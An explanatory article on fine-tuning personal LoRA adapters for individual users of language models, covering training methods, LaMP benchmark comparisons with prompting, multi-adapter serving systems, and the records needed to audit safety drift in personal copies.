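# Language models fine-tuned for individual users: safety, auditing and privacy

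## What is a personal copy of a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage as a sequence of short pieces called tokens, computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, and repeats. The numbers that govern this computation are the model's weights, and even a small modern model has more than a billion of them. Most users of a chatbot share one set of weights. A personal copy is a model in which the provider, or the user's own phone, has changed some of the weights for one person, so it answers somewhat differently from everybody else's. The shared model from which all such copies start is called the base model.

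Weights get their values from training. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Safety training is one use of fine-tuning. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as a request for a soup recipe, so developers train it further to refuse harmful requests and to be honest and careful. One common method trains the model on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more probable. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on training models to be both safe and helpful, used 6,000 pairs and a single pass through them in its experiments with this method. That is a modest amount of data, and some personalization systems use the same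 procedure to teach a model one person's taste. Safety training is only one layer of protection. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage.

### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

In prompt-based personalization, a provider leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds notes about the user, past conversations or retrieved documents to its input. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) reports that deployed systems mostly use two such methods: a memory file in the prompt, and a search index from which the system fetches relevant facts for each question.

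*Deep Personalization* (2026), a study of assistants that observe a user's screen, uses two methods to personalize a model for the same invented users. One keeps a list of at most 50 short notes per user in the prompt and lets a model add, revise and delete them. The other trains a separate set of extra weights for each user. The notes take up room in every prompt, but anyone with access can read and delete them. The extra weights take up no room in the prompt and need no lookup, but they contain no individual entries to delete. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) make a similar point in *Some Memories Must Fade*, where they write that an operator can directly add, update and remove entries in an external store but not in model weights.

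The same text can also have different effects in a prompt and in the weights. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), a model working through long tasks received a summary of its progress either as a note in the prompt or as a small weight update. It succeeded on 51.4 percent of tasks with neither, 49.3 percent with the note and 54.3 percent with the update. In episodes of more than 30 steps, newer observations displaced the note and the model repeated its earlier mistakes. These were agent tasks with no user to please, so the results are weak evidence about personalization, but they show that a weight update is more than a compact way to store a prompt. Weights don't always keep information better, however. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that memory held in weights worked well for recent material but became less reliable as facts aged, and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded.

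### How a small adapter changes a large model

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so a service that used it for personalization would have to store a complete model for each user. An adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen base model, avoids this. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft to adapt one model to many tasks (*LoRA*, 2021).

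Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes on the result, h = Wx. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the total of all the changes made in training, and ΔW has as many entries as W itself. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the useful part of this change is far simpler than its size suggests, and that the product of two thin matrices can stand in for it: ΔW = BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes

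h = Wx + BAx

Training adjusts only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BAx is zero and the personal copy initially behaves exactly like the base model. Most implementations multiply BAx by a constant, α/r, that sets how strongly the adapter affects the output.

In models with seven or eight billion weights, a matrix W is commonly 4096 by 4096, which is 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 frozen numbers in W. Multiplying by A reduces 4096 input numbers to 16, and multiplying by B turns those 16 into 4096 outputs, so the adapter can respond to only 16 independent patterns in its input. But the product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and adding it to W can change every entry, so a small adapter file doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior.

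A whole adapter consists of many such pairs. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, reports a total of 17.4 million parameters, or trained numbers, when every projection matrix in Qwen3-1.7B gets a pair of rank 16. Qwen3-1.7B is an open model with 28 layers and 1.7 billion weights. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 35 MB, about one percent of the 3.4 GB that the base model needs at the same precision. An adapter is even smaller relative to its base model when the model is larger or fewer matrices are adapted. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues made adapters of about 35 MB by using rank 4 on two matrices per layer. A hundred adapted models then needed about 354 GB of storage, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

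Whoever runs the copy can add BA to W once and use the result like any other model, without slowing it down, and can subtract BA later to get the base model back. They can also keep the adapter separate and swap it in when its owner sends a request, which lets one server handle many users.

### Three routes into the weights

What a LoRA adapter learns depends on its training data. Researchers have used three main kinds: records of what the user did, what the user liked, and facts about the user.

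Training on a user's history requires records in which the user's own choice or wording can serve as the right answer, such as a film description with the tag the user gave it or an article with the headline the user wrote. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) train an adapter on such pairs where they exist. Where a user has left only plain text, the adapter learns to predict the text's next token. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes training a model to restore a writer's own style to AI-edited prose. The input is an AI version of a passage, the target is what the person originally wrote, and only the person's words count towards the training score.

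This kind of training runs as a batch job once enough history has built up. In the phone system of Chen and colleagues, the vendor first trains an adapter for the task on public examples and ships it with the base model. The phone then continues training the adapter on the user's private records. The 19 users in their film-tagging experiment had between 92 and 251 films each. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) follows the same order and adds a control, an adapter trained on another user's history. With that adapter, most of the improvement in film tagging vanished, so the user's own adapter had learned something about the person as well as the task. Both studies used past records from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization, and neither followed people using their copies day to day.

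Preferences need a different sort of evidence, namely some sign that the user found one answer better than another. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind the *SHARD* experiments, turns a pair of answers into a training signal. For a question x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Users leave plenty of text they wrote but very few answers they rejected, so *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) samples several answers from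 the base model and treats the one least typical of the user as the rejected answer. *POPI* (2025) describes training a separate model for each user as infeasible in practice, and instead condenses the user's preferences into a text summary that goes in the prompt.

Preference training can also run while the user works. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever follows each of the assistant's actions as feedback. A reward model, which scores answers in the user's place, judges whether the action went well, taking a repeated question as a sign that it didn't and thanks as a sign that it did. If the user says what should have happened instead, the system extracts a hint and trains the model towards the answer it would have given had it seen that hint. The system switches to the updated weights at set points, so users don't have to wait for training to finish. The experiments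 used simulated users. The system can also train a single model on several users' sessions together, in which case the result is not strictly a personal copy.

In *Sleep-Time Training*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) train the assistant overnight. A second model reviews the day's sessions, corrects the steps that went wrong and checks the corrections by running them again. The assistant then trains on the results before the user returns. Their test covered one synthetic user over four days. By contrast, *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) needs no training run for each user, because a network trained on many users generates the LoRA update directly from a handful of interactions.

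The third use of weight changes is in-weight memory, in which the model learns facts about the user that would otherwise be kept in a notes file. The training data are statements or conversations, usually rewritten as questions and answers. In *On the Way to LLM Personalization* (2024), Magister, Metcalf and colleagues at Apple and the University of Cambridge had a model write questions about each of 100 constructed conversations. Some questions were about things that had never come up, because a model trained without such examples answered yes to everything. They then trained a rank-16 adapter on one conversation at a time, making ten passes over each. The system could then discard the conversation.

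In a design by Vijayvargiya and Lokesh at Samsung, a small controller decides whether to write each new event into the adapter, how many training steps to spend on it (between 20 and 150), and how quickly it should fade. To make an event fade, the system multiplies the affected columns of the adapter's matrix B by exp(−Δt/τ) over Δt days, with a large τ for something like a profession and a small one for what the user had for breakfast. They tested the design on 909 generated life histories because real ones seldom record when a fact stopped being true.

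### From UserAdapter to One PEFT Per User

Small trained supplements for individual users predate the chatbots that made them attractive. In *UserAdapter*, Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the star rating a particular reviewer would give. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, on reviews by many people, froze it, and then learned one vector for each new reviewer from at most 50 reviews. The system placed this vector in front of the text like an extra word. The network that produced the vector added less than 0.5 percent to the model's size for each user. By present definitions, UserAdapter falls between prompt and weights, because the vector enters through the input like a prompt but consists of trained numbers that are fitted to one person and can't be read as text.

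Within months, *UserIdentifier* (2021) introduced a competing design. It trained one shared model and put a fixed string of tokens in front of each user's text to identify the user, so only that string had to be stored for each person. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) still sorts methods by whether they use a shared module or separate ones.

In 2024 Tan and colleagues combined the separate-module design with LoRA and a much larger model. Their method, One PEFT Per User (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning), gives each person a LoRA adapter over a frozen Llama-2-7B, Meta's open model with seven billion weights. One advantage they claimed was that people could own their adapters and keep their histories away from a central service. They tested the method on seven LaMP tasks, choosing for each the 100 users with the longest histories,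 which favors the method. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) notes that personalizing for a single user requires enough data from that user, and that grouping similar people suits those with little data.

### What a test of the base model covers

Developers test a model before they release it, and the results can affect which safeguards they add. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Such tests apply to one fixed set of weights, W in the notation above, whereas a personal copy computes with W + BA. The adapter modifies the weights that store what the model learned in safety training. The base model's test results therefore do not directly establish that the copy will refuse everything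 the base model refuses, although it may well do so.

A LoRA adapter affects the model's computation on every input, not only on inputs about the subject it was trained on, because the term BAx is always part of that computation. Li trained an adapter for a small laboratory model on a single fact about an invented user, and found that the model's internal signals changed even on the unrelated words "The capital of France is". Such a change may not alter the model's answer. If it does, the copy has drifted. Drift is any change in a personal copy's behavior relative to the base model, whether or not anyone intended it.

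Concern that drift can affect a model's safety behavior dates to at least 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than malicious data did. The experiments used general datasets rather than one person's records, and the models tested are now old.

A copy can also change when nobody retrains its adapter. Chen and colleagues took adapters trained on one version of a four-billion-weight Qwen model and loaded them unchanged onto a refreshed version with the same architecture. The new combination changed 23 percent of the film tags that the old one had got right. The study measured accuracy, not safety, but a safety test result also applies only to one version of the base model with one revision (a fixed, saved state) of the adapter. A system that trains every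 night produces a new revision each time, which earlier test results do not cover.

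## What does training on one user gain over putting that user's details in the prompt?

A provider can avoid untested weight changes by putting the user's details in the prompt. Personal copies of the model are worth their extra risk only if they serve people better than such prompts do. Most of the evidence on this comes from LaMP (Language Model Personalization), the benchmark that both phone studies used.

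LaMP (2023) collects things that real people wrote or chose, and a model has to predict what the same person did in a new case. Seven of its tasks use public data. In movie tagging, which the phone studies used, the model chooses among 15 tags for each film. In news categorization, it picks the category of an article by a given writer. In product rating, it predicts a reviewer's rating, from one to five stars, from the text of the review. In citation identification, it chooses which of two papers a given researcher cited. In the other three tasks, the model writes a news headline, a title for a scholarly paper, or a tweet reworded in its author's style.

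Scoring is automatic. Accuracy is the share of correct choices, and the mean error in product rating is the average number of stars by which a guess is off. ROUGE-1 measures, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of the model's text overlaps with what the person actually wrote. These scores therefore show how well the model predicted someone's past behavior, not whether anybody liked the answers better.

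### Adapters against prompts in 2024

Tan and colleagues compared One PEFT Per User with two kinds of prompt. Retrieval prompting adds the one to four past records most similar to the current question, and profile prompting adds a summary of the user that a language model wrote from their history. For every method, the researchers first trained the base model on the tasks using other people's data.

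In movie tagging, the model without personalization was right 47.8 percent of the time. The adapter alone raised this to 60.0 percent, but putting four retrieved records in the prompt did slightly better, at 62.2 percent. The best result, 64.8 percent, came from combining the adapter with a profile and one retrieved record. The best prompt beat the adapter alone on five of the seven tasks, and the adapter alone was clearly better only in product rating, with a mean error of 0.179 stars against 0.214. The paper's claim to outperform every baseline holds when adapters and prompts are combined. Averaged over the tasks, adding the adapter improved scores by about 2.5 percent over a retrieval prompt and about 7 percent over a profile prompt.

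Adapters did have an advantage when the user's history contained nothing close to the question. The researchers reran four of the tasks with only each user's 100 least similar records. For scholarly titles, retrieval then scored 0.475, no better than the model without personalization (0.476), while an adapter trained on the same records scored 0.493. Training can pick up a habit that runs through all the records, even when there is no relevant one to retrieve. On tweets, retrieval still scored higher than the adapter.

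### Learning from many users at once

Later methods do most of the learning on data from many users and leave less to fit for each person.

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, a method that trains a second network to produce the adapter. The base model first summarizes the user's history, and a search adds past records relevant to the current question. A fixed encoder turns this text into a list of numbers. The second network takes the list, together with a label for one matrix in one layer, and outputs the entries of A and B for that matrix. To train the second network, the researchers plug its adapters into the frozen base model, measure the error in predicting what each user did later, and adjust the second network to reduce that error. Producing an adapter for a new user then takes 0.57 seconds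 instead of about 20, so the time saved exceeds the seven and a half hours of preparation after about 1,450 users.

On Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 200 test users per task, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.0 percent accuracy on the three classification tasks, compared with 56.8 percent for separately trained adapters and 57.5 percent for a prompt containing the user's whole history. Profile prompting did better on longer texts. It scored 0.308 ROUGE-1 on product reviews, against 0.247 for Profile-to-PEFT, and also led on abstracts and on essays about a given topic.

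Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, concentrate on people with short histories. MTA stands for merge-then-adapt. The system groups users by the content of their histories and trains a LoRA adapter for the most active user in each group. For a newcomer, it finds the two adapters whose owners have the most similar histories and blends them, giving the closer match more weight. It adds this blend to the base model's weights, freezes the result, and trains one more adapter, typically of rank 4, on the newcomer's own records. The layer then computes

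h = (W + ΔW_blend)x + BAx

The test used Llama-3-8B and, for each task, 100 users with short histories. MTA got 44.4 percent of film tags right, compared with 41.7 percent for separately trained adapters and 40.3 percent for the best retrieval prompt. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had only 72 questions and that MTA beat the separate adapters by two answers. The differences were larger in product rating, where the mean error was 0.198 stars for MTA, 0.243 for separate adapters and 0.396 for the retrieval prompt. In headline writing, skipping the last step, training on the user's own records, only lowered the score from 0.240 to 0.237, so almost all of the improvement came from other people's data. The researchers expect less benefit for users who resemble nobody in the bank.

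Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, leave the weight matrices as they are and adjust the signals that pass between layers. They first ran questions with and without personal details in the prompt and recorded how the details moved the internal signal x. For all users it moved in a common direction, with smaller individual differences around it. PerFit accordingly learns one shift from everybody's data and then a further shift for each person. Both have the form

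x + Rᵀ(Mx + b − Rx)

R projects the signal onto a few directions, Mx + b gives the values it should have along them, and Rᵀ maps the difference back into the signal. On Llama-2-7B, with about 100 long-history users per task, PerFit matched or beat separately trained adapters on the main measure in five of six tasks, while training 92.3 percent fewer parameters on average. In movie tagging it scored 63.0 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for the separate adapters. Its comparison with prompts is uneven, however. On headlines, the best retrieval prompt scored 0.110, while a model trained on the task without personal information scored 0.186, so most of PerFit's lead over prompting there reflects task training.

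*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reduces the part trained for each user to eight numbers. Much of what a personal adapter contains is evidently shared across users. In separately trained adapters, 32 directions, less than one percent of those available, captured between 54 and 68 percent of the weight changes (measured by their squared size) for users whose adapters had not been used to choose the directions.

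The LINEUP system therefore keeps a bank of 32 small adapters that all users share. It uses the user's history to select candidates from the bank, then combines four of them in proportions set partly by the current question. Finally, it changes the model's internal signal from h to h + aVc, where V is a matrix common to all users, a selects the positions in the text to correct, and c is the user's list of eight numbers. Ten training steps fit c to the user's records while everything else stays fixed. Training only these eight numbers also leaves much less room for individual drift than training a full adapter.

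### The methods side by side

Sui and colleagues ran all of these methods on Llama-2-7B. Each of the three tasks below had 100 or 101 test users, again people with long histories. The storage figures for MTA come from the product rating task, and the others come from the news categorization task.

| Method | Movie tagging, accuracy | Product rating, mean error | Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | Trained numbers kept per user | Shared by all users |
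|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 47.0% | 0.221 | 0.477 | none | none |
| One retrieved record in the prompt | 55.2% | 0.216 | 0.504 | none | none |
| One PEFT Per User | 61.9% | 0.181 | 0.535 | 8.39 MB | 12.58 MB |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 52.1% | 0.215 | 0.518 | none | 615 MB |
| MTA | 52.6% | 0.204 | 0.537 | 19.99 MB | 1,999 MB |
| PerFit | 63.2% | 0.172 | 0.524 | 1.57 MB | 2.36 MB |
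| LINEUP | 64.5% | 0.152 | 0.564 | 16 bytes | 151 MB |

LINEUP came first on every measure, including those for the three tasks not shown. The movie tagging result is based on 3,302 questions, but product rating and scholarly titles had only 112 and 107, or about one per user. The eight numbers contributed little, since LINEUP still tagged 63.4 percent of films correctly without the correction they control. The system also needs more than 16 bytes of information about each user, because it uses features of the user's history to choose from the shared bank.

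Profile-to-PEFT and MTA score lower than separate adapters in movie tagging here, although each scored higher than them in its own paper. The choice of test users is probably part of the reason, because they have long histories, which give a separate adapter plenty of data to learn from. The prompt in the table is also a weak baseline. It contains only one past record, whereas Tan and colleagues reached 62.2 percent in movie tagging with four records on the same base model, about the same as a separate adapter. The comparison did not include a profile prompt.

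### How much a few instructions can do

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used people's choices between answers instead of their past writing. Their data come from Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. They used about 115,000 votes to estimate how much users value accuracy, length, tables, links, emoji and other features, and how much these preferences vary between users. For example, the average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but an estimated 42 percent would rather have the same answer without one. They then simulated users with tastes drawn from these estimates and predicted which answers those users would choose.

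The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user. A router given the question and all ten models' answers, but no information about the user, picked answers with a predicted win rate of 54 percent against the baseline. A router also given the user's tastes reached 65 percent. In a smaller test with 100 simulated users and 100 questions, the prompt instead included each user's strongest preferences as at most four plain instructions. Gemini with these instructions won 68 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the personalized router on the same questions. Routing among six models' answers, generated with and without the instructions, reached 77 percent.

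The near tie between instructions and routing depends on links, which accounted for 42 percent of the gain from instructions. The estimates count a link as a benefit whether or not it works. If users didn't value links, instructions would win 61 percent of the time and routing 64 percent. Both figures assume the provider already knows the user's tastes. After learning them from 40 simulated choices, the router won 60 percent of the time.

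Fradkin and colleagues did not train weights for individual users, so their results don't show whether a personal copy of the model would beat four instructions. They also did not collect new votes on the personalized answers, and they assume that a person's tastes stay the same across questions. The tastes they measured mostly concern format, which is easy to describe in words. For such preferences, a provider should try an instruction before training an adapter.

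### Where changing the weights has helped

Training on one user helps most consistently with habits that people would struggle to describe, such as how strictly they rate products. Four of the studies compared adapters trained separately for each user with prompts at predicting product ratings, using base models with seven or eight billion weights, and the adapters had the smaller error in all four. In the Profile-to-PEFT experiments, even a prompt with the user's whole history had an error of 0.344 stars, compared with 0.281 for the adapters.

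For long histories, the clearest gain is speed. Tan and colleagues measured 462 milliseconds per answer with the whole history in the prompt and 40 milliseconds with a generated adapter, at nearly the same accuracy. But a prompt with a short profile took 67 milliseconds and was right 56.5 percent of the time, 1.5 percentage points less than the adapter. The case for training is therefore strongest when a short profile would leave out important details.

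Models small enough for a phone do not automatically benefit more from training on one user. When the same researchers repeated their tests on a Qwen model with three billion weights, separately trained adapters averaged 43.7 percent on the classification tasks, compared with 49.9 percent for retrieval prompting. Adapters from the second network averaged 56.5 percent, slightly above the 55.6 percent for the whole-history prompt, and ran about nine times as fast. The study did not include phones, where the saving in computation would matter most.

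There is limited evidence that training on one user captures personal style better than prompting does. Sui and colleagues measured how closely generated product reviews matched the user's own. Adapters trained separately for each user scored 0.346, compared with 0.322 for a prompt containing one past record and 0.402 for LINEUP. The study did not test profile prompting, which had outperformed both generated and separately trained adapters on product reviews in the Profile-to-PEFT study.

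*Small Is Enough* tested style more directly, using adapters trained on one scientist's papers to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs. Training took 10 to 68 minutes on a laptop, depending on the size of the model. Five language models rated how machine-like the text was on a ten-point scale, and the rewrites scored 5.3, compared with 6.9 for the AI-edited paragraphs and 3.5 for the scientist's own. But a classifier trained to recognize the scientist's writing gave the rewrites a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53, just above its cutoff of 0.5. The adapters therefore removed some mannerisms of AI prose but did not clearly restore the scientist's own. The study did not compare them with a prompt containing samples of the scientist's writing.

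## How can one server run a million personal copies?

To run many personal copies, a server keeps one base model in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), stores the adapters as files, and loads an adapter when its owner sends a request. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes such a system with a catalog of 1,000,000 adapters. One engine with four GPUs ran up to 64 of them at the same time. A server can therefore offer a million personal copies as long as only a few of their owners want an answer at once.

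### Merged and unmerged adapters

An adapter merged into W doesn't slow the model down, but each merged copy is a full set of weights that only one person can use. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so even a GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold at most five copies.

The server can instead leave W unchanged and compute BAx separately for each user. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, this adds less than one percent to the computation for each token.

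In return, different users' requests can share most of the computation. A GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce a single token, but it can apply them to many requests in nearly the same time as to one. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that one step took 11 milliseconds for a single short request and 13 milliseconds for a batch of 32. With longer texts, the same increase in batch size raised the time from 17 to 34 milliseconds. Merged copies can't share a batch this way because each has its own weights.

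Punica was one of two systems that introduced this method for large language models in late 2023. It multiplies all the requests in a batch by W together, and then a custom GPU program multiplies each one by its own user's A and B. With a seven-billion-weight model on one GPU, Punica produced about 1,044 tokens per second, whether the requests all used one adapter or each used a different one. The adapters contained random numbers, so the test measured speed but not the quality of the answers.

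The other system, *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory, which is much larger than GPU memory, and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. While one batch runs, it checks the queue and fetches adapters for the next. On one 80 GB GPU, it handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The rate hardly fell because the number of adapters in use at any moment stayed about the same. Merged copies handled 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory at 100. Merging was faster only when there was a single adapter, as on a phone with one owner.

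### The path of one request

S-LoRA assumes a fixed set of adapters in one machine's memory. MinT adds shared storage and tracks adapters as they change. For each trained behavior, called a policy, it keeps a policy record that lists the compatible base model, the adapter's rank, the matrices the adapter modifies, the latest training state and every adapter revision exported so far. Old revisions stay in storage until somebody removes them.

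Suppose a user whose adapter the provider retrained last night asks a question. MinT uses the policy name in the request to look up the user's record, selects a revision and passes the request to an engine that already holds the right base model. If the revision is in GPU memory, the engine can start at once. If it is in the engine's main memory, the engine first copies it to the GPU, which took about two milliseconds for the adapters in the Punica study. Otherwise, the engine must first fetch the file from shared storage and register the adapter.

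The engine then reads the prompt using this user's adapter, and the request joins a batch with those of other users. For request number i, each adapted layer computes

h_i = W x_i + B_i A_i x_i

W is the same for everyone, while A_i and B_i belong to the user who sent the request. Each step adds one token to every answer in the batch. Finished requests leave and waiting ones take their places, so the mix of users keeps changing.

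Keeping old revisions also allows rollback. If a night's training goes wrong, the provider can point the policy's name back to the previous revision without retraining. Mind Lab lists rollback among the system's functions, but its experiments focus on training, loading and speed.

### Why copies cannot normally share cached work

When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a key and a value for every token. These are lists of numbers that the layer uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The server caches them to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. If many conversations open with the same instructions, a provider with one shared model can process those instructions once and reuse the cache for all of them.

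Adapters usually prevent personal copies from sharing cached keys and values. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes how an adapter can change the matrices that produce them. A key that was W_K x in the base model becomes (W_K + B_K A_K)x in the personal copy, so it differs from user to user. An adapter that doesn't change these matrices still changes the input x to later layers. The engine therefore has to process the same instructions again for each copy and each new revision of a copy.

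Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested what happens if a server reuses the cache anyway. The base model read the prompt, and the adapter took over at the last token. The model had 1.7 billion weights, and the two adapters were trained for tasks rather than for individual users. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 54.4 to 49.8 percent. With a second adapter trained from a different random start, it fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. For questions about 2,000-token passages, the score fell from 69.4 to 62.8. But with an 8,000-token prompt already in the cache, reuse cut the wait for the first token of the answer from 486 milliseconds to 30.

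Rajput did not test safety behavior. Answers produced this way come partly from the base model and partly from the copy, so a safety test that runs the copy normally doesn't cover them.

*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids the mismatch by switching the adapter on only at a set point in the text. The keys and values before that point come from the base model, so every such adapter can use them. The keys and values of tokens generated after the switch remain specific to one adapter. Adapters must be trained for this method, so a provider can't apply it to the ones it already has.

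### A million adapters stored, 64 in a batch

The phone adapters described earlier, for a model with 1.7 billion weights, take up 35 MB each. A million of them would need

1,000,000 × 35 MB = 35,000,000 MB = 35 TB

A million full copies of the same model, at 3.4 GB each, would need 3,400 TB. Storing one 35 MB revision per user instead would need 35 TB. The saving shrinks if the provider keeps old revisions for rollback or audits. Thirty nightly revisions for every user would need 1,050 TB.

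MinT's catalog takes up about 106 TB, at 105.58 MB per file. The files are this large even though the adapters have a rank of only 1, because the base model, Qwen3-30B, contains many small expert networks with their own adapter matrices. The build took 38.5 hours, or about seven adapters per second, which suggests that Mind Lab generated the files for the test rather than training each on one person's data. A check of 256 adapters found that all could be read, but did not examine how they behaved.

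Far fewer adapters fit in main memory. Once loaded, one of these adapters took up about 587 MB across the engine's four worker processes. The engine kept 369 adapters in memory when requests repeatedly used the same 512, and 550 when requests used 2,048 different ones.

With 64 adapters loaded in advance, the engine handled two requests per second and began every answer within five seconds. At four per second, it met that limit for only 72.1 percent of requests. The exchanges were short, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of at most 64. If a million users each sent one such request a day, spread evenly through the day, about 12 would arrive every second. That is about six times the rate at which this engine met the limit for every request, even if all the adapters were already loaded.

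Loading makes the problem worse because an engine loads adapters one at a time. When 16 requests arrived for 16 adapters that were not in memory, the first adapter was ready after 1.4 seconds and the last after 23.3 seconds. Much of the delay came from the file format, which split each adapter into 37,248 small pieces. Packing these into 672 larger pieces cut the loading step itself from 1.39 to 0.16 seconds.

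Loading new adapters can also slow requests from users whose adapters are already loaded. In one test, users began sending requests to newly added adapters immediately, and the slowest five percent of requests to the old adapters then waited 24 seconds or more for a first token. MinT can load new adapters in the background and make them available only when they are ready. This reduced the wait to 9.6 seconds, but preparing 32 adapters took 409 seconds. At that rate, one engine would need almost five months to prepare a million. A provider that retrains every user's adapter overnight would have to leave most of them in storage until their owners send a request.

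### How well the tests match a personal service

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined papers on 62 systems that serve many variants of one base model. Among the 47 systems whose papers stated the number of adapters in the main experiment, the median was 20. For ten systems, the papers reported a run with 1,000 or more adapters, usually in a separate scaling test. That count leaves out MinT's million adapters, because its serving tests used 64 loaded adapters.

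The reported speedups are hard to compare. Twenty-seven of the papers used vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, as a baseline, but they set it up in at least five different ways. S-LoRA's speedup of up to four times was over merged copies, before vLLM had built-in adapter support. Over vLLM's current adapter support, the reported gains were 5 to 9 percent for one 2026 system and up to three times for another.

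The bigger gap for personalization is in traffic data. Kliukovkin found no public record of requests to a language-model service that shows which adapter each request used. Thirty-three systems were tested in at least one experiment where both the arrival times and the popularity of adapters were synthetic. We therefore don't know how often a real user would have to wait for an adapter to load.

The available evidence comes from shared adapters, whose use is very uneven. Kliukovkin also surveyed 7,051 public adapters for seven base models and found that one percent of them received 30 percent of recent downloads. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, counted 874 adapters in records from Alibaba's image-generation service. The most popular five percent accounted for 53.5 percent of all uses, and the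 median adapter was used five times. A small cache works well for such traffic because a few popular adapters serve a large share of the requests. A personal adapter has only one user, so it can't become popular. Caching would still help when the same person sends several messages in a row, but results from shared adapters probably overstate how well it would work for personal copies.

The survey also suggests that 35 TB is a low estimate for larger models. The median public adapter had a rank of 16, and three quarters modified all seven main matrices in each layer. For base models with eight billion weights, the median file was 160 MiB, usually with four bytes per number. A million such files would occupy about 168 TB, or half that at two bytes per number.

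### Records for a later audit

If a user reports that a personal copy gave a dangerous answer last week, an investigator must first find out which weights produced it. The name of the user's policy isn't enough, because it may have pointed to several revisions since then. The provider would need to log the adapter revision and the exact base model version with every answer, and keep each revision's file after replacing it. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, would show whether the file had been altered since.

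Mind Lab similarly records, for each test score, the revision, the base model, the matrices the adapter modifies, the prompt format, the scoring method and the serving path. Before attributing a score to a revision, MinT also compares the adapter loaded on its own with the same adapter on the shared server, in case the server affected the score. An audit of a personal service would need this information for ordinary answers as well.

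The investigator would also want to know which data and settings produced the revision, and which earlier revision it started from. *On the Scaling of PEFT*, which proposes adapters as lasting personal models, includes this provenance in what MinT manages. MinT's policy records keep the training state and the model's own attempts that later updates learn from. If a user's conversations were used for training, the log would have to identify those too.

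These records are useful only if they can be linked. The Alibaba data consist of one file with the time of each request but no adapter names, and another with adapter names but no times. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to match the two, so nobody can tell from the published files which adapter answered a particular request. The company may hold the link internally.

Running the copy again may not reproduce the answer, even with the right revision. Balusamy and Mohan (2026), in *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, gave the same prompts to the same adapters ten times, always choosing the most probable token. The later outputs differed from the first in 17.3 percent of comparisons on mathematics problems and 15.0 percent on programming tasks. The cause was part of vLLM's adapter code, which divides a sum among parallel workers and adds their results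 in whatever order they finish. Because computers round at every step, the order slightly changes the total. This can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and so alter the rest of the output.

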